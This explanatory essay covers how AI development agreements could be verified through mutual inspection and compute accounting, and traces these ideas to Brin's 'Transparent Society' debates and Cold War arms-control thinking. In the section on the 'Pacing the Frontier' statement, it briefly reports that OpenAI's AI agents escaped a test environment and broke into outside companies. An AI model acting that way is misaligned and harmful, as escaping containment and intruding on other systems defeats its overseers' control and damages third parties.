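# Mutual transparency in proposals for verifying AI development agreements

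## What verifying an AI agreement means, and who gets to see whom

An AI development agreement is a commitment between states or between companies to limit which AI systems they build, how fast they build them, or when they release them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps that commitment. Such agreements mostly concern frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI models. These developers are rivals, and each has reason to fear that another will sign and then carry on as before. Many proposals address that fear by letting the parties observe one another's work. Transparency is reciprocal when each party that observes another must accept observation in return.

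*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a government's fear that a carelessly built AI system would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If a state holds back alone, it loses ground to its rivals, and the danger remains because someone else builds the system anyway. It might gladly accept a limit that bound everyone, but only if it could check that others were complying.

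### What an agreement might limit

The simplest option is for a treaty to limit the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, by capping the number of arithmetic operations in any one run. A treaty could instead cap the number of chips a party owns, require the party to register them, or restrict automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, calls for legislation with speed limits on automated AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

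A rule could also bar wide release of a model until it has passed tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of tests of how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction.

None of these rules is quite what people care about. A verifier can establish that a company stayed under a limit on operations without knowing whether the limit was low enough to make anyone safer, so a perfectly verified agreement could still be useless. Baker and colleagues treat whether the limit is low enough as a separate problem, which is reasonable in a paper on verification.

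### Why chips are the usual thing to check

Most proposals start from compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, which verifiers can measure in operations or in chips. Chips are easier to monitor than code and research ideas, which are easy to copy and fit on a drive, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised processors housed in a building and drawing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that few companies make the chips, so the supply chain can be monitored, and that the size of a training run is sometimes a rough proxy for how risky the model is. In their low-tech version of a check, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because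 developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

A verifier can know where the chips are without knowing what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to check how the chips are used. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

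Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the ceiling then takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so if the operator proves that a little over a fifth of them went to something else, no run of that size can have happened there. But the unexplained hours at two such sites could add up to a violation, so the verifier has to total them across all sites. A lower ceiling leaves room for fewer unexplained hours. At 10²⁵ operations, the operator must account for about 92% of the site's hours.

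In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

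Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would stay at a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan likes the measure as a research tool but points out that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Loss is also harder for a suspicious rival to check than the number of chips in a hall, which an inspector can count, because the company has to report its loss figures or let someone in to measure them.

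### Verification, monitoring, trust and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting observations. A power meter monitors a data centre with or without an agreement. Its readings become part of verification when someone compares them with a rule or with what the operator declared. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute obey the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A declared site is a data centre that a party has reported under an agreement, and an undeclared site is one it has not reported. The two checks need different methods, because even perfect instruments at every declared site would not detect chips at an undeclared one.

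Scher and Thiergart contrast verified agreements with "trust-backed" ones, in which the parties rely on goodwill. Verified agreements still require trust, but in the sensors, the inspectors and the firms that made the chips rather than in a rival's promises. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into the chips themselves.

Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as penalties, withdrawal, or a cut in chip supplies. It can overlap with verification. Turning inspectors away does not prove that a party broke the underlying rule, but Baker and colleagues note that others could presume it did, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Some devices could also both report on a chip and restrict it. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement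 action that uses such devices.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this would work today. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years, given serious effort, and without speculative technology. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. But they also think that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which brings the two views closer. Governments that admit inspectors can therefore start sooner than those that insist on remote and confidential checks, which need technology that is still to be developed.

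### Five ways of seeing

"Transparency" covers several arrangements that have little in common except that somebody sees something.

| Arrangement | Who watches | Who controls what the watcher sees | Can the watched party look back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way surveillance | One party, from outside | The watcher, as far as its methods reach | Not by right |
| Mutual inspection | Each party to the agreement | Both parties, through agreed terms | Yes |
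| Inspection by a third body | An evaluator or agency | The agreement, or the host's contract with the inspector | Not usually |
| Disclosure to the public | Anyone who cares to read | The party that discloses | No |
| Citizens watching the powerful | Private people and groups | Nobody fully; much depends on leaks and published records | Often, and more easily than the citizens can |

An intelligence agency that counts another country's data centres from satellite photographs is conducting one-way surveillance. It is using national technical means, a state's own ways of observing another from outside, and needs nobody's permission. Baker and colleagues consider intelligence work well precedented and possible for one state alone, but more adversarial than other methods and harder for third parties to confirm. Two states that spy on each other can each see something of the other, but neither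 has promised the other anything and each hides what it can.

Harack and colleagues sketch the kind of bargain that mutual inspection needs. The parties would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build another, "mutually verified" data centre to process the results. Because both sides would have examined that facility, neither would have to rely on the other's computers. The facility would run the checks without exposing the private data behind them.

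A third body already works inside one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn from such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public and rival developers therefore have an independent verdict but little of the evidence behind it.

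Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) is an example of disclosure to the public. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its compute. Anthropic proposed the measures itself and published a snapshot of its own figures, which it expects would shift if developers coordinated on pacing. It also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would add inspection by a third party to the public disclosure.

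*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, on the industry's rivalries. The group is an example of citizens watching the powerful. Such groups have no right of entry and no treaty behind them. Whistleblowers can look similar, but the programmes Baker and colleagues propose are narrow and non-public. An employee would report to the verification system, not to the newspapers.

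Mutual inspection is the only one of the five that is reciprocal by design. A company that gives METR access does not get access to METR or to its competitors in return. If every company did the same, they would all be equally exposed to METR, but they still could not inspect one another.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Verifying AI agreements was mostly a subject for specialists until the summer of 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents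 had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies.

The signatories chose the word "pace" carefully. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. The signatories wanted the means to pause or slow development later, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but did want the option, with support from a third party when the time came.

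There were 1,134 signatories at publication. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 19 September the total had reached 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind appear on the later list. Rank-and-file staff were less well represented. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced a tally that used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

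Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording. Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of doom.

Critics responded immediately. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky observed that the companies could just stop. The signatories had already argued in their statement that whoever stops alone loses to whoever does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back together but each does worse by holding back alone. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories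 paced themselves. Verification is meant to address this question by letting each side make its restraint depend on evidence of the other's. Verification does much less to address the suspicion that large companies want rules to keep small ones out.

In September six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as believing that domestic rules could make the risk very small, and disagrees. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international deal. If Lifland is right, outside evaluators at a few American companies will not be enough, and rival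 governments will have to see inside each other's data centres.

The writer David Brin argued in the 1990s, before any of these plans, that people could live with being watched if they could watch the watchers. Critics raised objections about power, concealment and misuse. Both sides were discussing citizens, police and officials. Unlike a person watched by a street camera, a state can refuse an inspector, run its own spies and leave a treaty. Do the same objections apply to mutual surveillance among states and companies?

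## The 1990s argument for reciprocal transparency and three objections to it

David Brin, a science-fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, made his case for mutual surveillance in a December 1996 *Wired* article and a May 1998 book, *The Transparent Society*. He tried out part of the book at the Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference, and in The Register's *The Transparent Society revisited* (2008) he remembers the audience as "both helpful and actively hostile". In the same article, Michael Froomkin, a law professor, observes that many people had laughed at the book, that scholars still cited it ten years later, and that few admitted in public to agreeing with it.

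### Two cities

In the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin asks the reader to imagine two cities ten or twenty years in the future. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post, and street crime has almost vanished. Only the police can watch the camera feeds in the first city, while anyone in the second can watch any of them on a wristwatch. A woman walking home late there checks that nobody is waiting around the corner. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter follows the rules carefully because she knows strangers are watching. The police station has cameras too, including in the room where officers watch the feeds.

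The two cities have the same cameras and the same crime rate, and differ in who gets to look. The second city still has some privacy, since homes are off limits and some indoor places ban cameras. Brin admits that he would find it hard to get used to either city. He claims only that anyone forced to choose would take the second, and his critics mostly disputed whether people must choose between only those two.

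### The steps of the argument

Brin starts by forecasting that cheap surveillance will come whatever anyone does. The English town of King's Lynn had installed sixty cameras, and by 1998 Britain had more than 300,000. Brin reports that crime near the King's Lynn cameras fell to a seventieth of its earlier level. That figure is startling, but his forecast requires only that cameras be cheap and popular. The price of a camera disguised as a clock radio or a toaster fell from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997. Brin expected palm-sized drones to follow, along with databases that combined people's purchases, medical records and finances.

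The next premise is that privacy rules will restrain the weak but not the powerful. Brin cites the novelist Robert Heinlein's line that the main effect of privacy laws is to make the bugs smaller. He argues that the rich, the police and the technically skilled will always be better than ordinary people at planting and detecting bugs. Encryption gives little protection if a camera hidden in the ceiling records every keystroke. In the first city, the authorities could announce that the cameras are gone when they have only replaced them with smaller ones, and residents might believe them.

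Brin then argues that accountability depends on visibility. Criticism is the only cure he knows for error, but leaders hate it and have the means to suppress it, and people can't criticise what they can't see. He adds that diners in a restaurant seldom stare at one another because others would catch them doing it. Paper screens between the tables would make things worse, since a nosy diner could peer through a hole unnoticed. The restaurant example relies on a separate mechanism from criticism, in which visibility protects people by exposing anyone who stares, and being caught is embarrassing enough to deter them.

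He concludes that ordinary people must be able to see the powerful as clearly as the powerful can see them. He calls this reciprocal transparency. Econlib adapts one of his tables, which makes the logic easy to follow.

| | Government uses surveillance technology | Government lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens use it** | Transparent society | Unstable government |
| **Citizens lack it** | Oppression | Privacy utopia |

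If surveillance is inevitable and laws cannot restrain the powerful, the right-hand column is unavailable, and the only options left are a transparent society and oppression. Transparency is then clearly preferable, so Brin's argument depends heavily on whether he was justified in ruling out that column.

### Why these choices and not others?

The sharpest version of that question came from the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people with high hopes for technology. On 9 December 1996 Hal Finney, a programmer and a supporter of encryption, complained there that Brin thought privacy was evil and wanted to restructure society to prevent it. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Caltech, partly took Brin's side in *Brin on Privacy* (Hanson, 1996), agreeing that a huge loss of privacy was inevitable. But he asked why Brin treated some outcomes, such as cameras in the streets, as fixed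 and others, such as cameras in police stations, as open to choice.

In *Re: Brin on Privacy*, Brin (1996) found the question unclear. He said that he valued his own privacy but expected to lose it, and that he wanted a light saber because armour would be useless. He also said that the powerful might have a brief chance to put up barriers against the light.

A few hours later, Hanson tried again with the opposite assumption, that citizens will never be able to watch officials but can still decide whether officials watch them. Privacy is then the obvious policy, because this assumption removes the top row of the table, and privacy utopia is better than oppression. Hanson used this case to argue that Brin's conclusion followed almost entirely from an undefended assumption about what people could still change. He did not claim that the case described the real situation.

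Brin granted the next day that this was a basic assumption and said that history supported it. He wrote that no mass government had ever known as much about its people as the American one did, that no mass citizenry had ever been as free, and that each time the government had asked for more information, the public had demanded more openness in return. Hanson answered that he could not see what these correlations had to do with the question, and he was right. Even if freedom has always gone with open government, that is evidence only that open government is worth having, not that people can get it or that they cannot keep their own secrets.

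Brin also argued that if nobody could watch the powerful, it would not matter "an iota" whether citizens had encryption, because storm troopers could break down the door. Hanson thought this was exaggerated. Authoritarian regimes differ greatly in how badly they treat people, and how hard it is to crush each person affects how many they crush. Encryption could therefore be worth having even if it only made repression harder.

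Others doubted the forecast itself. Damien Sullivan (1996), in *Re: Brin on privacy*, agreed that it would be better for everyone to watch than for one group to do so, but thought Brin had not proved that people would be watched at all. He pointed out that people can squash small bugs and use other bugs to hunt very small ones, and that a home could probably stay private even if the street could not. Hanson's undated essay *Privacy and Policy* predicted much less privacy in physical life and possibly more online. Hanson was inclined to agree with Brin about police stations. But Brin wanted every powerful person to be visible, in industry, entertainment, universities and the military, and would rather make most lives transparent than let some of the powerful escape scrutiny. Hanson suggested holding the privacy of the powerful constant and asking how much everyone else should have. On that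 framing, Brin's case for exposing ordinary people is much weaker, because exposing them no longer makes the powerful more visible.

### Privacy as control over information about oneself

In his first reply, Brin had challenged anyone to name a case in which secrecy for the poor had made them freer. He said nobody could, and that every gain in freedom had come with a better view of the powerful. Finney (1996), in *Re: Brin on Privacy*, answered this challenge on 12 December. He defined freedom as control over one's own actions and privacy as control over information about oneself, which makes privacy an extension of freedom to information. He argued that people had always escaped control by avoidance, such as by keeping away from the soldier, the tax collector and the census taker, or by leaving a small town where everyone knew their business. Historians seldom record such escapes, since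 someone who hides successfully leaves little trace.

That last remark is a good answer to Brin's "zero percent", because the historical record would contain few such successes even if there had been many. Finney also cited Nazi Germany, where the authorities first identified Jews and then murdered them. He admitted that this example showed lost privacy leading to lost freedom, which was not quite what Brin had asked for. His best direct example was the American Revolution, which he traced to colonists who had grown used to being left alone.

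Brin claimed the same revolution for his own side, as a revolt about accountability, so the example did not settle the dispute. His better reply was that privacy, unlike freedom, is relative. What one person considers privacy, another may consider a lack of accountability, particularly if the first person becomes rich. He listed five dangerous centres of power (government, oligarchs, criminals, religions and the technical elite) and complained that Finney worried only about government. He argued that any tool of secrecy Finney gave to ordinary people would also be available to powerful groups, who would use it more effectively.

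The two also disagreed about what Brin was proposing. Finney said he was content to wait and see whether the forecast came true, but the advocacy bothered him. He paraphrased an unpublished draft in which Brin wanted to forbid messages that the average person could not read. Brin insisted a week later that he had never said he would ban encryption.

In *Re: Brin on privacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, proposed privacy for citizens and none for officials. He wanted legal encryption for everyone and round-the-clock public video of every official, with an exception for "secret weapons and such". Hanson pointed out that "and such" covered a lot. Governments negotiate with one another over trade and pollution, and a government whose position was known to everyone would be at a disadvantage, although he thought that might be worth accepting. Participants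 in the exchange rarely considered how openness would affect a government's dealings with other governments.

Yudkowsky's proposal is in the table's "unstable government" corner. Sullivan (1998), who had read the book's manuscript, writes in *Re: "Transparent" Monoculture* that Brin would have been happy for the masses to keep their privacy while they scrutinised the powerful, but did not believe it could happen. So the disagreement is again about Hanson's question of what is possible.

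### Who will still be able to hide?

On 16 December 1996 another subscriber asked Brin how anybody could stop the powerful from using encryption, given that conspirators want secrecy more than anyone else. Brin replied that the powerful employ subordinates, who can leak documents and blow the whistle. He also expected people to grow suspicious of secrecy, especially in the powerful, and to shame those caught practising it. He conceded that the secretive would win in the short term.

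The point about flunkies is much stronger than the one about shame. A large conspiracy needs staff, and any of them could leak it. Shame works on people who care what their neighbours think, and people planning a coup may not. Brin also acknowledged that relying on anonymous informants was awkward for someone known to dislike anonymity, and cheerfully called himself a pragmatist.

The subject came up again in November 1997, when Sullivan (1997) wrote in *Re: Transparent Society* that Brin preferred a surveillance society to an anonymous one. The cryptographer Wei Dai objected to the wording under the same title (Dai, 1997). He used "surveillance society" for one in which only the government can spy, and "transparent society" for one in which everyone can spy on everyone else. He added that even Brin's transparent society would be incomplete, because people could still hide things at a higher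 cost.

Dai was thinking partly about the money wasted on hiding things. If hiding were impossible, nobody would spend anything on it. If it only became more expensive, people would hide fewer things but spend more on each, so the total waste might go up or down. A partly transparent society might therefore have none of the benefits of a fully transparent one.

The next day Dai objected that only the rich could afford privacy, through private messengers, country houses and bug-proof offices, while everyone else would live in the open. He also asked why those who controlled the surveillance equipment would share it. He questioned whether a government would install all the cameras and then let the public use them, and who would pay to break codes and then give away the messages. He thought a transparent society was very unlikely, so arguing for one would mostly make a surveillance society more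 likely.

Sullivan replied that Brin thought technology favoured the spies, and that anyone who took trouble to hide would attract attention. He admitted that he could not remember Brin addressing the point about the rich very directly. On sharing, he cited the Freedom of Information Act, cheap cameras in the shops, a commercial spy satellite on the way, and voters who could demand access to public cameras. That is a fair answer about street cameras, but it does not explain who would publish the decoded messages. The Freedom of Information Act is also a mixed example, because Brin himself complains in his first chapter that some officials respond to requests by stalling and citing national security.

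### Watching between enemies

In *"Transparent" Monoculture*, Reilly Jones (1998) argued that mutual watching works well inside a community with shared morals, as it did in monasteries and Puritan villages, but fails between polities whose ideals conflict. This objection matters more for transparency between states than for street cameras. Members of a monastery agree on what counts as a fault, but enemies do not, and each will use what it sees against the other. Civilisations that regard outside criticism of their beliefs as destructive would refuse to be watched, and pressing them to accept it would lead to conflict. Jones also thought it ludicrous to expect the powerful to submit to observation by those beneath them.

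Sullivan replied that Brin's scheme needed no generosity from the powerful, because openness arises from everyone prying into everyone else, which he called "Mutual Assured Surveillance". On the objection about enemies, he cited the physicist Edward Teller, who had argued that openness was America's strength in the Cold War and that gains to science, markets and government would far outweigh anything the KGB learned by wandering around.

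Teller and Jones did not quite address each other's arguments. Teller, as Sullivan reports it, argued that a country should be open whether or not its enemy is, so his argument is no reason to expect the enemy to reciprocate. Jones was attacking total exposure, down to the details of private life. Two hostile states might still agree to a narrow exchange of information about something they both feared. Brin hints at why they would want to in his first chapter, where he cites Hanson's view that wars start when one side misjudges the other's power or determination.

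### Cameras that never turn round

Finney returned to the subject in August 1998 on a cryptography mailing list. He could see the attraction of fully enforceable laws that also applied to the people who made them, but he worried that majorities would use such power to impose conventional morality. Perry Metzger, another participant, refused to support a transparent society until every American could watch on television what was happening inside the National Security Agency's headquarters at Fort Meade. He doubted that the security services would ever apply surveillance to themselves.

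Finney (1998), in *Re: An Essay on Freedom, Anonymity…*, thought that supporters of transparency were "getting a free ride on the issue of practicality" because people were comparing idealised visions of the future without asking how to reach them. Finney warned that well-meant arguments for transparency could lead to widespread monitoring of everyone except those in power.

Dai had given much the same warning nine months earlier, and it is persuasive because of the order in which the two parts of Brin's programme would be built. The authorities want to watch the public but resist being watched themselves. If they build surveillance of the public first, they will have what they wanted and little reason to continue. Brin has to answer that this surveillance is coming anyway, so supporting transparency concedes nothing. That answer depends on the premise Hanson had found undefended.

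### The police officer and the citizen

A decade later, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that Brin's scheme would fail even if both sides could see each other perfectly. He describes a police officer who stops someone and demands identification. With a name, the officer can search databases, open a record or add the person to a watch list. The citizen can ask for the officer's name too but can do very little with it, so equal disclosure gives the officer much more power over the citizen than it gives the citizen over the officer.

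Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as the exponent in an equation for the value of new information. He does not write out the equation. To illustrate, suppose information *I* is worth *I*<sup>*p*</sup> to someone with power *p*, and that the citizen has a power of 1 and the officer a power of 2. If each learns 10 units about the other, the citizen gains 10 and the officer gains 100. If each learns 20, the gains are 20 and 400. The gap grows from 90 to 380, although the exchange was equal both times. Two people with the same exponent would gain equally, which fits Schneier's view that mutual disclosure can keep the balance between equals.

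Schneier therefore wants openness to apply mostly to government, where he thinks it is generally good because it narrows the difference in power between government and ordinary people. Forcing openness on ordinary people, in his view, widens that difference. Yudkowsky had proposed something close to this in 1996. Schneier's example is Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in a lift. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury.

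Brin's reply from the same year, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argued that secrecy makes the exponent worse, because if the powerful gain more from each piece of information, they also gain more from each secret. He argued that free societies had dealt with this by setting elites against one another, such as unions against managers and regulators against tycoons. Citizens could also raise their common exponent by pooling their influence in campaigning organisations. He noted that Schneier had ended up praising citizens who record the police, which was just what Brin had been recommending. He also objected that if only dangerous elites are to be made transparent, the elites themselves would probably decide who counts as dangerous.

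That last question is a real difficulty for Schneier. The rest of the reply concedes more than Brin seems to notice. Unions, regulators and campaigning groups protect people because they can act on what they see, by striking, suing, fining or embarrassing. Crespo's recording mattered because there was a court to hear it. Brin wrote that judges throw out arrests of people who film the police "every time". He gave no count, and even if he is right, the camera is useful because of the judge. *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, a review, gives the rather convincing example of politicians who openly reward donors with sugar import quotas. The practice continues because each person who loses by it loses too little to change their vote.

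### The three objections

The *asymmetry objection*, which Schneier stated most clearly, is that equal visibility does not protect the weaker party when power is unequal. It challenges Brin's premise that accountability comes from visibility. Brin may well be right that accountability requires visibility, but his argument also depends on visibility being enough, or nearly enough. It may not be, because a citizen who knows a police officer's name may still be unable to hold the officer accountable. Anyone defending Brin has to explain what the weaker party can do with what it sees.

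The *evasion objection* is that those with the most to hide will still be able to hide it. The subscriber who questioned Brin in December 1996 raised it, and Dai added that hiding would become a luxury for the rich. The objection challenges the forecast that surveillance will reach everyone, including the powerful. Brin's own premise about privacy rules strengthens it. If the powerful can evade laws against spying because they have better technology and more money, they can presumably evade laws against secrecy too. His best reply is that they cannot hide alone, and the people who help them may talk.

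The *abuse objection* is that whoever controls a monitoring system built for one purpose will use it for others, or that someone else will seize control of it. Metzger and Finney feared such abuse when they imagined cameras that watched the public but never the security services. Finney had also warned in 1997 that separate records of purchases, payments and web browsing would merge into a complete dossier on each person. Brin was aware of the risk. His first chapter describes microphones that police departments had installed to locate gunfire, and engineers who said it would be simple to upgrade them to listen through bedroom windows. An official assured everyone that they would never go that far. The objection challenges the last step of Brin's argument, that people can get the cameras turned on the powerful and keep them there. If they cannot, helping to build the system leaves them in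 the first city.

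## How much the AI proposals owe to that argument

The three objections apply to any scheme of mutual watching, whatever its origin. The origin still matters, because a plan that grew out of Brin's argument would probably share its premises. Brin assumed that surveillance was coming whether people agreed to it or not. Arms-control negotiators assume nearly the opposite, that a state can refuse to let anyone in and so needs a reason to agree. Plans for verifying AI agreements start from the negotiators' assumption, and they look much more like arms control adapted to data centres than like Brin's second city.

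### What would show descent

A citation would be the clearest evidence that a verification plan owes something to Brin. A shared author would also count, as would a statement by the plan's designers that they got the idea from him. Belonging to the same circle as Brin is weaker evidence, because people can argue with him for years without adopting his ideas.

One such connection is through Yudkowsky, who debated Brin's argument on the Extropians list in 1996, when he was seventeen. He later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote one of the main reports on verification. Yudkowsky therefore knew the argument, but this does not show that Scher and Thiergart used it.

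Resemblance to Brin's argument is even weaker evidence of influence, because two rivals who would both accept a limit but distrust each other can think of inspection on their own. A better test is whether a proposal shares the distinctive feature of Brin's version, which is that ordinary people can see inside the police station. Treaty plans mostly show the evidence to governments and inspectors but not to the public. The outside evaluators at Anthropic come a little closer, because they publish their conclusions.

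The case that the AI proposals did not derive from Brin's argument therefore rests on dates, this missing feature and Brin's own testimony. It does not draw on the bibliographies of the verification reports, and it would be weaker if those acknowledged a substantial debt to Brin.

### Bohr, Eisenhower and Teller

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr tried and failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before an arms race began. He made the case again in a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, calling for an "open world" in which countries would have access to information about one another.

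President Eisenhower made a more concrete offer at Geneva in July 1955. Under his Open Skies proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. This was fully reciprocal transparency, proposed decades before Brin argued for it. Khrushchev dismissed it as a spying scheme, and he had a point. The Soviets could already learn a great deal about America from its newspapers and maps, so the Americans would have learned much more than the Soviets from an equal exchange of photographs.

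By 1960 the subject had a specialist literature. *Arms Control*, a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus* published that year, included an essay by Edward Teller on "the Principle of Openness" and one by the physicist Bernard Feld on inspection techniques. There was some borrowing between the two traditions, but in this case a defender of Brin borrowed from the Cold War, when Sullivan cited Teller against Jones's objection about enemies.

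The AI plans also borrow from the Cold War. For example, Baker and colleagues use nuclear non-proliferation as their model for handling a refused inspection.

### Openness as a weapon

A second connection runs through the technology enthusiasts around the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. The institute published an essay by Kantrowitz (1989), a Dartmouth engineering professor and one of its advisers, who took the essay's central phrase, "the weapon of openness", from Bohr.

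Kantrowitz defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. Openness also informs adversaries, so he counts it as a weapon only if a society gains more strength from it than they do. He thinks this is usually the case in a long peacetime rivalry, because technology advances by trial and the removal of errors. Anyone can correct an ordinary error, but removing a "cherished" error means fighting the powerful people who have staked their money or prestige on it. In open science that fight takes place in journals and meetings, while in a secret project it becomes office politics and the stronger faction wins.

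Kantrowitz also argues that secrecy corrupts an organisation slowly. He uses this to explain why secret wartime projects could succeed, since they were new and their staff had not yet learned to use secrecy to get ahead.

Kantrowitz's best example is his reply to Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. Inman had objected to open research in cryptography because a few outside mathematicians might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz answers that if foreign agencies working in secret would miss what a handful of academics could find, the NSA might be missing things too. But the NSA turned out to have known about differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking method, many years before academics published it. Many private companies also develop their products in secret without failing. The essay also claims that technology advanced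 fastest in the most open societies, but this has the weakness Hanson found in Brin's history: it is a correlation that could have other explanations.

Like Brin, Kantrowitz treats outside criticism as the cure for error. But he wanted the United States to open some of its research on missile defence "even if no reciprocal steps were taken by the Soviets". Under an AI treaty, by contrast, each side opens up only because the other does. Kantrowitz comes closer to the treaty plans at the end of his essay, where he names AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as fields whose military uses might rival nuclear weapons. He writes that satellites and arms-control treaties had provided enough openness to live with the bomb, but that the new technologies would require "much more".

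### Inspecting each other's laboratories

Drexler had already worked through the problem of verification in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book is mainly about assemblers, hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves, but it treats advanced AI as a parallel danger. Drexler judged a verifiable worldwide ban on both almost impossible. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which gives a treaty something definite to prohibit, whereas computing leads to AI in small, profitable steps with no natural place to stop. Reactors are also big enough for inspectors to find, but AI software is intangible, and Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

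Drexler concluded that verification would take constant inspection of each side's laboratories by the other side's experts. That would be as intimate as working together, so he asked whether rivals might develop the technology jointly. He doubted this would be enough, because rivals could be evenly matched and still in danger, like two gunmen with their weapons drawn. He preferred what he called active shields, automated defences that could not be used to attack. If the democracies built them alone, other countries could inspect the key designs, components and production steps to check what the shields would and would not do. Drexler argued that "know-what isn't the same as know-how", so he thought such inspections were possible without giving all the technology away.

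Designers of AI verification now want something very close to that distinction. They want a rival to be able to confirm a fact about a training run without learning how to repeat it. They also have an answer to the basement hacker, because AI does have a bulky physical component, the chips. That answer gets weaker as capable models need less compute, and Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests this is happening.

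Drexler also worried about states spying on their own citizens. A state could plant tiny listening devices everywhere and use speech-understanding AI to monitor everyone, without employing half the population to do it. His remedies were checks and balances, public scrutiny and the rule of law, and he did not propose giving citizens listening devices of their own.

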